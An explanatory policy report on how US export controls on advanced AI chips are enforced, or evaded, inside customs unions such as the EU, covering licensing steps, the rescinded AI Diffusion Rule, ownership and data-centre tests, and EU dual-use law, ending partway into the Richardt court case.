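# Enforcing AI chip export controls inside customs unions and open-border areas

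## What export controls rely on at a border, and what a customs union removes

An export control is a legal rule that requires a licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain destinations or users, or for certain uses. Governments apply such rules to weapons and to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has also applied them to the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, mainly to keep those chips from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

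A customs union is a group of countries that charge no duties on one another's goods and share a single tariff on goods from outside. The best-known is the European Union, whose members have also had no routine customs checks at their shared borders since 1993. Without those checks, it is harder to enforce an export control that allows sales to one member but restricts sales to its neighbour, because chips that lawfully enter the unrestricted country can be driven to the restricted one without passing through customs.

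### Why Washington controls AI chips, and how buyers get them

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips at once, so limiting access to chips is roughly a way to limit models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reasons for the controls in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule in force since 19 November 2026. It said that enough computing power lets a foreign state or company train and run models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage, sabotage and disinformation. Much of the worry concerns diversion, the movement of a chip to a place, user or use that its authorisation does not cover. A restriction on a friendly country may therefore have more to do with where its chips might go next than with the country itself. Some analysts doubt the security rationale. Davies's *What impact will the US' new AI chip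 export restrictions have* (Euronews, January 2025) reports that Antonia Hmaidi of the Mercator Institute for China Studies thought an earlier version of the controls served to preserve American supremacy in AI.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several routes by which chips reach their users. Some customers buy directly from a designer such as Nvidia. Others buy complete machines from server makers such as Dell, Lenovo or Super Micro. The rest buy through distributors and resellers. The few big distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to the final customer. They supply resellers, which are mostly small firms spread around the world. On the longest route, a chip changes hands four times, going from designer to server maker to distributor to reseller to user, and the designer knows about the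 user only from what others report.

### The licensing sequence

An exporter first has to know whether US law covers the item, and for advanced AI chips it nearly always does, wherever they are made. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations (EAR) cover US-origin goods anywhere in the world. They also cover foreign-made advanced chips that are the direct product of certain US technology or software, or that come from a plant built around equipment of that kind. Such a chip made in Taiwan and sold in Frankfurt is still under US jurisdiction. BIS kept this worldwide reach when it rewrote other parts of the chip rules in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

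The rest follows the order set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR*. The exporter classifies the item by finding its entry on the Commerce Control List, the official catalogue of controlled goods. The most capable AI chips fall under entry 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Exporters do this classification themselves, and a mistake does not excuse a missing licence.

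The exporter next checks the country of ultimate destination. For most goods, an X in that country's row of a chart means a licence is required. AI chips have their own list of countries, which contains the groups of states that BIS regards as security concerns, including China. Since November 2026 it has also included Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of what BIS calls a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

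Even if the destination country is permitted, the exporter must check who will receive the chips and how they will be used, because BIS bars or restricts some buyers and some uses everywhere. If any of these checks triggers a licence requirement, the exporter looks for a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions attached. If no exception applies, it applies to BIS for a licence and waits for a decision.

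The box moves only after that. Before it leaves the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder files the shipment's details in an electronic system, which returns a number as proof of filing. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can all see the filing. Customs officers can compare it with the licence and the box, and hold the box if something does not match.

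The obligation continues after delivery. A re-export, which *What is a reexport?* by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes as a shipment "from one foreign country" to another, requires the same checks on item, destination, user and use. A foreign firm that skips them risks civil penalties and losing its right to receive American goods. A resale inside one country can also need a licence, because some BIS rules cover changes of user or use within the same country, which BIS calls in-country transfers.

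Most of this is paperwork that the exporter does alone. A border adds an outside official who can stop the shipment. That check is far from complete. Avellar and Grunewald rate tracing export documents as low in effectiveness because traders can forge papers and hide behind shell companies, and they expect it to catch only actors of low to moderate sophistication. Still, a smuggler who has to cross a customs border must either avoid the post or make a false statement to an official, and that statement can be used as evidence later.

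### What release for free circulation takes away

Goods from outside the EU get one full customs examination when they enter its market, under a procedure called "release for free circulation". According to *Import. Release of goods for free circulation*, a page from Spain's tax agency, the Agencia Tributaria, the procedure involves collecting duties and other charges and applying trade measures, restrictions and bans. The goods then become "Union goods", with the same status as goods made in the EU. Under Article 134 of the Union Customs Code, the EU's common customs law, this change of status ends customs supervision, according to the freight company Tudor International Freight's explainer *What is release for free circulation?* (2020). The Council of the EU's *The EU customs union* says goods then circulate without further tariffs or border checks.

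All EU members share the same customs law, but national officers apply it. German officers in Frankfurt therefore also clear goods on behalf of Austria, under EU and German rules. They are not responsible for enforcing an American limit on chips for Austria.

A Frankfurt firm that sends servers to Zurich, outside the customs union, files an export declaration. German customs can ask for a licence and hold the lorry, and Swiss customs records the arrival. If the firm sends the same servers to Vienna, there is no export declaration, no chance to hold the lorry at a crossing, and no arrival record. The classification is still correct, the American licence requirement still applies, and the seller still has to ask about the user, but no official checks any of this at the border.

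### Free trade areas, customs unions, the single market and Schengen

People often use "open borders" for four different arrangements, and only some of them affect a shipment of chips.

In a free trade area, members drop tariffs on one another's goods, but each keeps its own tariff toward everyone else. They have to keep their customs posts, because importers would otherwise bring goods in through the member with the lowest tariff. One example, the ASEAN Free Trade Area in Southeast Asia, includes four of the five countries that BIS added in November 2026 and the Philippines, which BIS did not add. Chips shipped from Manila to Kuala Lumpur still pass through Malaysian customs.

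A customs union removes that reason for having posts, though they may stay for other reasons. Turkey has had a customs union with the EU for industrial goods since the end of 1995, and lorries still stop at the Bulgarian border with a certificate of their cargo's status. Inside the EU, too, customs posts still stood along the Irish land border after the members had completed their customs union, according to *Customs Union Basics*, an Irish legal explainer from legalblog.ie.

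The single market, a set of common product rules and tax arrangements that the members launched with the Single European Act of 1986, removed most of the border posts. Because of it, a pallet of servers can travel from Frankfurt to Vienna with an invoice and a delivery note, just as it would to Munich. A single market would not be enough without a customs union. Norway takes part in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area but is outside the customs union, so goods from Germany still need a customs declaration to enter Norway.

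Schengen covers the movement of people, and its members do not routinely check passports at the borders they share. Ireland is in the customs union and the single market but outside Schengen, so a container from Rotterdam reaches Dublin without a customs declaration, while a passenger on the same ferry has to show identification.

Norway and Switzerland are the reverse case. They joined Schengen but stayed out of the customs union, mostly to keep control of their trade policy. Norwegians voted against EU membership in 1972 and 1994, but Norway joined Schengen with its Nordic neighbours to preserve the passport-free travel their citizens had shared since the 1950s. Swiss voters approved Schengen in 2005. Members of the customs union cannot set their own tariffs, and both countries protect their farmers with high ones. Members also cannot sign their own trade deals on goods, such as the one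 Switzerland signed with China in 2013. A driver taking chips to Zurich may therefore never show a passport but must still make a customs declaration, and only the declaration matters for export controls.

### When the line comes from outside, and when it comes from inside

Two different mismatches can arise in a zone without internal checks, and discussions of "the EU loophole" tend to run them together.

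In one, an outside government treats the members differently. For example, the United States might allow chips to Germany but limit them to Austria. Chips could then go from Germany to Austria without leaving the zone, so no customs officer would handle a declaration during the diversion. The members cannot fix this themselves because they did not set the rules, and they may not want to help. When the United States proposed treating EU members differently in January 2025, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, responded that the whole EU should be able to buy American chips without limits, as Davies reported. Mercosur, a South American customs union at least on paper, has a milder version of the problem today. BIS put Brazil on its November 2026 list without its Mercosur partners Argentina, Paraguay and Uruguay, but the members still run customs checks on trade with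 one another, which reduces the problem.

In the other mismatch, members apply different controls to the outside world. The EU has a common list of dual-use goods, but each member runs its own licensing and enforcement, according to Chambers' *International Trade 2026* (2025), a guide for practising lawyers. Some members also add controls of their own. A trader who expects a refusal in one country can move stock to an affiliate in another and ship from there. A customs officer at the outer border then sees a declaration, but applies the more lenient member's decision. Members can fix this by aligning their rules, whereas coordination between Austria and Germany would not remove an American cap on Austria.

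### Two thousand chips in Frankfurt

Suppose a distributor in Frankfurt buys 2,000 restricted AI chips. At eight chips per server, a common layout, that is 250 servers, or a few lorry-loads. The American rule sets no cap for Germany, but Austria has reached its national cap, so every further chip for Austria needs a licence. Some weeks later, a data centre in Vienna orders all 250 servers.

The rule is hypothetical. Under current law neither Germany nor Austria is on the list of countries for which AI chips need a licence. The pairing comes from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers. BIS never enforced that rule and has now rescinded it. Davies used the pairing at the time to ask whether the importer would have to apply for a licence in Austria. The answer under the EAR is fairly clear. The move is a re-export, because the chips go from one foreign country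 to another, so whoever sends or takes them across would have to apply to BIS. That could be the Frankfurt distributor or the Viennese buyer who comes to collect them. If the American exporter had known from the start that the chips would only pass through Frankfurt, its own sale would have counted as an export to Austria.

Under EU customs law the same trip is an ordinary delivery. The EU's dual-use rules require permission for some transfers between members, but only for particularly sensitive items. The American requirement applies as well, and the Bureau of Industry and Security states that complying with foreign law does not excuse anyone from it.

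Several people could notice the move, each from a different angle:

| Who | What they can see | Why they may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The distributor | The order, the buyer and the delivery address | The buyer may give a German address and move the chips later |
| The haulier | Both addresses on the waybill | It seldom knows what US law requires for the contents |
| The chip designer or server maker | The original sale, perhaps a later support request from Vienna | It has no routine view of resales |
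| BIS | An export filing with a German recipient | Nobody files anything for the second leg |
| German customs | The arrival in Frankfurt | Its supervision ended at release |
| Austrian customs | Nothing | The chips arrive as Union goods |
| Tax offices in both countries | A sale between two firms and its value, in their VAT reports | The reports do not identify the chips |
| Statistical offices | Monthly returns on trade between members, which larger firms must file | The product codes also cover ordinary computer parts |

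The distributor is best placed to see where the chips go, and it is liable under the US EAR even if it is foreign. Nvidia and the server makers are liable for what a reseller does only if they have "knowledge" of a planned diversion, as Avellar and Grunewald explain. They must ask questions when they see warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid information. But a German firm's order for 2,000 chips, with a German delivery address, is a weak warning sign when Germany is unrestricted.

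Better customs data would not close this gap. The EU is building a central customs data hub, which Chambers expects to begin operating in 2028, but a delivery from Frankfurt to Vienna produces no customs record.

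## Choosing where to draw the line: countries, companies, sites or the outer border

A rule that caps chip exports to Austria but not to Germany depends on where the chips end up, which no official records once they are inside the EU. A government can instead base the restriction on the company that buys the chips and whoever owns it, approve particular data centres and forbid the chips to be anywhere else, or treat the whole customs union as one destination with the same terms for every member. Each option requires the enforcing agency to monitor something different, and some are much easier to monitor than others. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 combined country, company and site tests, which makes it the best case for comparing them.

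### The country line in the AI Diffusion Rule

Before 2025, American controls on AI chips covered a list of countries that concerned Washington, plus companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries or Macau, wherever those companies operated. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) instead required a licence for the most advanced chips worldwide, but exempted buyers in 18 trusted foreign countries and territories. Ten of the 18 were EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The list left out the other 17 members, including Austria, Poland, Portugal, Greece, Luxembourg and the three Baltic states, but included Norway, which is outside the EU customs union.

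BIS gave two criteria for the list. The government had to have measures against diversion of advanced technology, and the country had to have an environment in which firms would use AI to advance interests the country shared with the United States. Both criteria apply to one country at a time, but Germany can have excellent licensing officers and still have nobody checking lorries crossing into Austria.

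Countries that were neither on the list nor under an arms embargo got a national cap, the same for each of them, of 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The law firm Perkins Coie, in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, converted the cap to about 50,000 chips. That implies about 15,800 TPP per chip, close to Nvidia's H100. The rule's other limits convert at the same rate:

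| Limit in the AI Diffusion Rule | TPP | Roughly, in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order shipment that the seller must report in advance | 3.2 million | 200 |
| Small-order exemption, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Buyer in a trusted country whose certificate must go to BIS | 253 million | 16,000 |
| National cap, total for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Approved company's allowance in one country, start of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
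| The same allowance in 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Because the allowance is measured in computing power, a chip twice as fast uses twice as much of it. The cap also did not vary with population, so Malta, with about half a million people, had the same allowance as Poland, with about 37 million.

BIS would normally approve a licence application below the cap and would refuse one above it. A government could get its cap raised by up to 100% if it assured Washington that it would protect the chips.

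Under the exemption for trusted countries, the buyer and its ultimate parent company both had to be in one of the 18 places, so an Austrian-owned firm in Frankfurt could not have used it. The owner of the chips also had to sign a one-time certificate promising, among other things, not to pass them to anyone located or headquartered outside those places without BIS's permission. A German-owned distributor buying 2,000 chips would have signed the certificate and given it to its supplier. The supplier had to forward it to BIS only when the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, about eight times this order, so BIS would not have received a copy.

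The certificate would have made a later sale to Vienna easier to punish, because the distributor could not easily claim ignorance, but it would have done little to reveal the sale. Enforcing a line between countries requires knowing where each chip is after the first delivery.

The count against each country's cap had the same weakness, because BIS planned to measure it from the purchase orders attached to licence applications. Chips driven from Frankfurt to Vienna without a licence would not have been added to Austria's total. BIS also would not have noticed if a company licensed chips for Malta, which had allowance to spare, and installed them in Poland after Poland had reached its cap. Buyers willing to break the rule could therefore have treated the separate caps as one pool.

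### Thirty buyers of 1,700 chips

The small-order exemption also offered a way around the cap without smuggling. BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* let a single buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a licence. BIS reasoned that this was well below the amount anyone needs to train the most advanced models. The cap counted only licensed chips, so chips bought under the exemption did not count toward it.

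Thirty buyers taking 1,700 chips each would receive 51,000, more than the cap of about 50,000. Measured in TPP, the rule's unit, 30 exempt allowances total 807 million against a cap of 790 million, while 29 total 780.1 million, so it takes at least 30 buyers to exceed the cap in one year. Because the cap covered three years and the exemption renewed every January, ten buyers using their full allowance in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would also reach 807 million. These chips would be in addition to the 50,000 that BIS could license.

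BIS had foreseen some of this. It defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so 30 subsidiaries of one group shared a single allowance. The buyer had to certify that it had not used up its allowance for the year, and the seller had to send BIS a copy within 30 days of the shipment. Sellers also had to give advance notice of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 chips. BIS could have added up the certificates for Austria, but it would still have had to work out whether 30 apparently separate owners were connected.

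If they were, nobody had broken the rule. The 30 lots become a problem if they serve one customer. The exemption did not cover transfers within a country, so the owners could not have used it to sell the chips to one another. But they could have put their servers in the same building, or rented them all to one client, which is a matter for controls on rented computing power.

Thirty Swiss buyers could have done the same, so the customs union does not cause this weakness. But someone could at least have checked the Swiss certificates against customs records.

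The Frankfurt distributor could not have used the exemption for its Viennese order, because 2,000 chips was above the limit for one buyer and BIS excluded sales made through distributors. Two unrelated Viennese firms buying 1,000 chips each directly from an American server maker would both have qualified.

### European objections and the case for the rule

Poland, the Baltic states and members of the European Parliament objected to the split, along with the two European commissioners who wanted unlimited access for the whole EU. The objections from the east were awkward for Washington because Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are all NATO members that border Russia. BIS left them off the list but included Ireland, which is militarily neutral, so it was not choosing countries by military alliance.

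A company choosing between Warsaw and Berlin for a data centre would also have had a reason unrelated to power supply or engineers to pick Berlin. That distortion matters more inside a single market than between two ordinary trading partners, because the members have spent decades removing barriers of this kind.

Defenders of the rule reasonably argued that if a government controls only the countries it worries about, every other country becomes a possible route for chips to reach them. Under the earlier controls, a Chinese company that could not buy chips in China could look for a seller or an affiliate elsewhere, and BIS cited public reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to do this. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank,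 adds that companies from third countries could buy the chips directly, since most of them needed no licence. A worldwide licence requirement at least let BIS see who was buying, where and for what, and CSIS judged that the rule, together with a companion rule on chip factories, closed most of the loopholes.

Later events gave this argument some support. Quartz (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, reported that Chinese AI companies may have obtained Nvidia's Blackwell processors through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia after BIS stopped enforcing the rule. A single unnamed source in the chip supply chain put the number in the hundreds of thousands, but the true figure is uncertain. If that estimate is even roughly right, more chips went through this gap in about a year than several national caps would have allowed in three.

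The defenders could also say that BIS's main target was not lorry-loads of chips but the very large clusters that train the most advanced models, which it wanted to keep in low-risk places. Such a cluster needs a building and a power supply that are hard to hide, so a cap on Austria might have worked against a giant data centre near Vienna even if it could not stop 250 servers being moved by road.

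The diversion Reuters found involved companies with Chinese parents in places such as Malaysia. That is good evidence for checking ownership and for requiring licences in Malaysia, but much weaker evidence for dividing the EU by capping chip exports to Poland.

### Non-enforcement, repeal and a successor

Companies were supposed to start complying on 15 May 2025. That month BIS announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce its new requirements, but it left the text in the regulations. On 8 June 2026, *§ 742.6 Regional stability* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, still contained the worldwide licence requirement and the cap of 790 million TPP.

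By then BIS had also added a newer policy on China. On paper, BIS would refuse any licence for Austria beyond the cap, but for China it would consider licences case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP and a certain memory speed, a range that includes the H100. Exporters had to learn from a press release that BIS was not applying the Austrian rule.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, concluded on 12 May 2026 that BIS's press release announcement was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The decision did not bring the Diffusion Rule back into force.

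Meanwhile, BIS had drafted a replacement, a final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation". It sent the rule to the White House office that reviews regulations on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The plan, according to the government's regulatory agenda, was to repeal portions of the Diffusion Rule and put a more streamlined framework in its place. As of 5 June, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) still identified no replacement.

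The successor is a rule on remote access, which BIS (2026) announced on 15 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it takes effect at once but the agency can still revise it. BIS credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with drafting it. According to the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule at the same time. The repeal removed the caps from the regulations about 18 months after BIS had stopped enforcing them.

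The new rule returns to the older method of listing the countries where a licence is needed. According to Morrison Foerster, it restores the licence requirements that applied before 2025 and adds the five countries already mentioned, including Indonesia and Brazil. The line between countries no longer divides the EU.

### The buyer's parent company

The headquarters test is based on who ultimately owns the buyer. If a group based in Shenzhen owned the Viennese data centre, the Frankfurt distributor would need an American licence to sell to it, even if the group took delivery in Frankfurt. This is a great advantage for a customs union, because the control does not depend on an internal border.

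The United States introduced the test for AI chips on 17 November 2023. It covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in the group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. The Diffusion Rule moved the test for the most advanced chips into a new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, some exporters wondered whether the older test still applied.

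BIS answered a year later in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May. It confirmed that the test had applied all along, including to subsidiaries outside China. The non-enforcement policy covered only buyers without a parent in the listed countries. BIS added that genuine data-centre operators could keep using and servicing chips they already had until further notice.

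Reuters investigated this gap. A BIS spokesperson told reporters that the guidance only clarified requirements in place since 2023, which would mean that unlicensed sales to Chinese subsidiaries were unlawful throughout. But for enforcement, a year in which sellers could plausibly say they had misread the law is nearly as bad as a year without the law. The gap arose because BIS had drafted a working ownership test as part of a location test that was about to disappear.

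To apply the headquarters test, a seller has to find out who owns the buyer, which is harder than reading a delivery address. Company registers show the direct shareholders, but the chain of ownership may run through several countries, and a nominee can hold shares for someone else. Ownership can also change after delivery without another shipment. Most of the work in applying the test is therefore checking the buyer before the sale.

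The ownership test also doesn't catch buyers without a suspicious parent company. An Austrian-owned company in Vienna would pass, as would a small Polish reseller that meant to send the chips on to China. Ownership is therefore only a partial guide if Washington is worried about what happens to the chips after an innocent-looking purchase, and it is irrelevant if the aim is to limit how much computing power is in Austria.

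The November 2026 rule applies the test in the other direction, to exempt buyers. In the five newly listed countries, qualifying buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent can avoid the licence requirement if the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company expanding in Kuala Lumpur may therefore need no licence when a German competitor in the same city does. This is defensible as a judgement about risk, because American courts can easily exercise authority over an American parent. A European government might reasonably also see it as a commercial advantage for American companies.

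### The approved data centre

BIS can also approve particular users and the places where they keep their chips. It opened its "validated end user" scheme to data centres in October 2024. A company that passed the review could receive chips without a separate licence for each order, as long as it met security requirements. The Diffusion Rule split the scheme in two.

Universal status was for companies with headquarters in the United States or the 18 trusted places. One authorisation let such a company build data centres almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. In return, BIS required it to keep no more than 25% of its worldwide computing power outside the United States and the trusted places, and no more than 7% in any other single country. Companies based in the United States also had to keep at least half of their total there.

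These ceilings could be more generous than the national caps. A company with a million H100-class chips could have put 7% of them, or 70,000, in Austria, while the national cap allowed about 50,000 for all licensed buyers there combined. To check the 7% limit, BIS needed to know the company's computing power in Austria and its worldwide total, including subsidiaries and parents. Only the company was likely to know both.

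Companies from most of the world could seek national status, which gave each one a separate allowance in each country where it was approved. The allowance rose from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. BIS set it to stay about 12 months behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. Several companies could hold the status in one country, and their chips did not count toward the national cap, so the cap mainly constrained buyers that BIS had not vetted. By 2027, an approved Austrian company could have had an allowance more than six times Austria's entire national cap.

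Both versions gave the inspector a short list of places. The applicant was normally the owner of the chips, and any other company that operated them needed its own authorisation. A universal validated end user had to tell BIS about each new data centre 180 days before any chips went there. An inspector could visit each address and count the chips without knowing what had crossed any border. A missing chip would be a breach whether it had moved within the customs union or left it.

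The drawback is that a review involving several government departments suits a data centre with 50,000 chips, but not a university that wants 64 or a distributor that buys stock before it has customers. The Frankfurt distributor, for example, does not know its buyers' addresses when it places an order.

The United States has also drawn the line by company in the Gulf customs union. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman have had a common external tariff since 2003, and BIS's October 2023 rule put all six under the same licence requirement. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions.

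G42 would need new permission to move its chips to Riyadh, just as it would to move them to a country outside the union. No neighbouring state has free access to the chips, so a smuggler can't buy them there first and carry them across the border. The Gulf states also still run customs posts on their shared land borders, so a lorry from Abu Dhabi to Riyadh has to stop. Both facts make the arrangement easier to police than the German and Austrian one, but it depends on having a few very large buyers, and the EU has many more, most of them small.

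### The outer border

The remaining option is to give every member of the union the same terms and enforce the controls at the outer border. This fits the customs system best. A shipment from Frankfurt to Vienna would be treated like one from Frankfurt to Munich, and the next check would come when the chips left the union.

Drawing the line at the EU's outer border means Washington has to choose one level of trust for all 27 members. If it exempts them all, its control is only as strong as the member with the weakest border checks, but restricting them all burdens German and Dutch buyers because of doubts about other countries. If Washington set a single cap for the whole EU, the members would have to agree among themselves how to divide it. Officers at the outer border can act on an American restriction only where European law contains a matching one.

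Since May 2025 the United States has in practice treated Germany and Austria alike, letting buyers in both countries import AI chips freely unless they have a Chinese parent. European governments would like to keep it that way, and in 2026 their worry shifted to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains among friendly countries. In April, *EU splits on US-led initiative* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the EU was divided over joining. It mainly wanted to avoid a new export-control regime for AI chips that would strain the internal market. Some member states were eager to join for access to chips, while others feared depending on American technology.

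The EU joined Pax Silica in June, according to Jacob Helberg, the initiative's American architect. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), published in the Chinese state-run Global Times, relayed this from the Financial Times. Germany, the Netherlands and Greece announced their own participation at the same time, and Finland and Sweden had already joined. French critics called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe". The Commission pointed out that the declaration is a political statement with no legal force.

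The mixture of national and EU signatures matters for chips because Washington could someday give better access to countries that signed individually. That would again divide the single market, though along a different line. Greece, which the Diffusion Rule capped, would be in the favoured group. A member that had relied on the EU's signature alone might be in the less favoured group, as Austria was in January 2025. The declaration is non-binding and does not tie chip access to individual signatures, so the concern for now is what Washington might attach to membership later.

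The fear grew in the autumn, when the United States proposed turning Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact, to be endorsed in San Francisco in mid-November. EU countries complained of vague definitions and risks to their freedom to regulate, Euronews reported in *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

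## Fitting the control to the zone's own law: lessons from EU dual-use rules

Dual-use goods move through the EU's market, which has no internal checks, almost as if the EU were one country, and the control applies when they leave. The *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021) requires a company to have a licence to export any item on the common EU list, Annex I (Article 3), and defines "export" as sending goods out of the EU's customs territory (Article 2). A server sent from Frankfurt to Vienna stays inside that territory, so EU law does not count the shipment as an export.

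The exporter applies to the authorities of the member state where it has its seat, and their licence is valid throughout the EU (Article 12). A Viennese firm can ship from Hamburg with an Austrian licence, and German customs will accept it.

Koutrakos (2000), in *The Reform of Common Rules on Exports of Dual-Use Goods*, explains why a single market needs common export rules. Without them, exporters could ship through the member with the laxest controls. That member would gain business, and the others would either come under pressure to loosen their own controls or start restricting sales to their neighbours, which would damage the single market. The members accepted this reasoning, but negotiations on the first regulation, agreed in 1994, were long and acrimonious because each member had to let goods leave its territory under another member's licence.

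The current regulation gives member states some protection against one another's mistakes. Before granting a licence, a member state must check whether another has refused an essentially identical transaction and, if so, consult it (Article 16). It can still grant the licence, but must explain why. A member state has a stronger right when the goods are on its territory and another state is handling the application. If the Frankfurt distributor stored servers in Vienna and asked Germany for a licence to send them to Malaysia, Germany would have to consult Austria, and an Austrian objection within ten working days would bind Germany (Article 14).

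### Licences for transfers between members

Article 11 contains the exceptions to free movement. Anyone sending an item on Annex IV, a much shorter list, from one member state to another needs a licence from the state it leaves. The list's headings in *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) include stealth technology and cryptanalysis (code-breaking). According to *Intra-Union Transfer of Dual-Use Items*, a guidance page from Austria's economy ministry (BMWET), the list also covers most nuclear-related goods. An Austrian company sending an Annex IV item to Munich generally has to supply an end-use certificate, a technical description and a recent extract from the company register.

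Koutrakos reports that in 1998 the European Commission proposed replacing these internal licences with a duty to notify the authorities after the transfer. The governments kept the licences. They had agreed to free movement for most dual-use goods but would not extend it to the most dangerous ones.

Article 11(2) covers goods that are only passing through another member state. It lets a member state require a licence for the transfer of other dual-use items to another member state if three conditions hold at the time of the transfer. The sender or the authorities must know that the final destination is outside the EU. Direct export to that destination must require a licence and not already be covered by a general or global authorisation. No processing of the goods can be planned in the second member state.

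Suppose the Frankfurt distributor knows that its Viennese customer will send the 250 servers on to Shenzhen. If exporting the servers to China requires a licence, Germany may also require one for the transfer to Vienna. Running them in Vienna for a week would hardly count as processing that prevents this. But if the distributor believes that the servers will stay in Vienna, and German officials know nothing to the contrary, Germany cannot use this rule to require a licence. The rule therefore catches a careless or openly complicit seller much more easily than a deceived one.

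Each government must also pass its own legislation to use this power. The European Commission's *Information Note* (2022) lists these national measures for exporters. Under Austria's guidance, only Annex IV items need a licence to go from Austria to another member state, which suggests that Austria has not used the power.

Even when a transfer needs a licence, Article 11(6) rules out checks at the internal border. Officials may check it only through the ordinary controls they apply across the EU without discrimination, such as an audit of a company's records. Under Article 11(7), the conditions for a transfer between member states may not be stricter than those for exporting the same item to a non-EU country, so Germany could not lawfully make it harder to send a server to Austria than to Switzerland.

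Article 11(9) requires the commercial documents for any Annex I item moving between members, including contracts, order confirmations, invoices and dispatch notes, to state clearly that the item is subject to controls if it leaves the EU. If the Viennese buyer later ships the servers to China, it will find it hard to claim it did not know about the controls. But the statement does not address the servers' entry into Austria, and the seller does not send a copy to any authority.

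Article 11(8) comes closer to what an American control would need. It lets a member state require additional information about outgoing transfers of encryption products, even when those transfers need no licence. EU law can therefore allow a reporting duty inside the market without a border check, although only for one category of goods.

### Goods outside the common list

A fixed list cannot anticipate every dangerous sale, so the regulation has "catch-all" clauses for unlisted goods. Under Article 4, a company needs an export licence if the authorities tell it that its goods may be for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles that can carry them. The same applies to military uses in a country under an arms embargo, and to parts for illegally exported military equipment. An exporter that knows of such a use must report it, and a member state may pass a law requiring a licence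 where the exporter only has grounds for suspicion. Article 5 has a similar rule for surveillance technology that might be used for repression.

For AI chips, the obvious case is military use in China, but the clause may not cover it. The regulation counts only arms embargoes imposed by a formal decision of the Council of the EU, the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the UN Security Council. The EU's embargo on China rests on a political declaration by European leaders in 1989, after the Tiananmen Square killings, so a Chinese buyer's lawyer could reasonably argue that it does not meet the definition.

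Members can also act on their own. Article 9 lets a member ban exports of unlisted goods, or require a licence for them, for reasons of public security, including preventing terrorism, or human rights. The member must notify the Commission, which publishes all the national lists together. Article 10 lets other members use such a list. If the Netherlands controls a machine and Belgium does not, Belgian officials can tell a Belgian exporter that it needs a licence if the intended use raises security or human rights concerns.

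Article 10 reduces but does not remove the risk that an exporter will move its goods to a neighbouring member state. Belgian officials have to learn of the planned export before they can inform the exporter, and they judge the use for themselves. Neither Article 9 nor Article 10 applies to a sale that ends inside the EU.

### What the Court allows on security grounds

Before the current regulation existed, the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had to decide how far a member state could act alone. Its best-known ruling on this question, *Criminal proceedings against Aimé Richardt and Les Accessoires Scientifiques SNC* (1991), involved American technology in free circulation.

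Richardt ran a French company that had agreed to sell a Soviet purchasing agency in Moscow a production unit for bubble memory, an early type of computer storage. The unit included an American-made etching machine that was already in free circulation in France. Richardt completed the export formalities there, but Aeroflot cancelled the flight from Paris, and Air France took the cargo by lorry to Luxembourg airport. Customs seized the machine there in May 1985. Luxembourg required a special licence for the transit of strategic goods to the Soviet Union, and the authorities claimed that inaccurate declarations concealed what the machine was.

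A Luxembourg court acquitted Richardt and his co-defendants but ordered the machine confiscated. An appeal court reversed the confiscation, reasoning that the cargo's transit document made a Luxembourg licence unnecessary. The case then went to the European Court of Justice.

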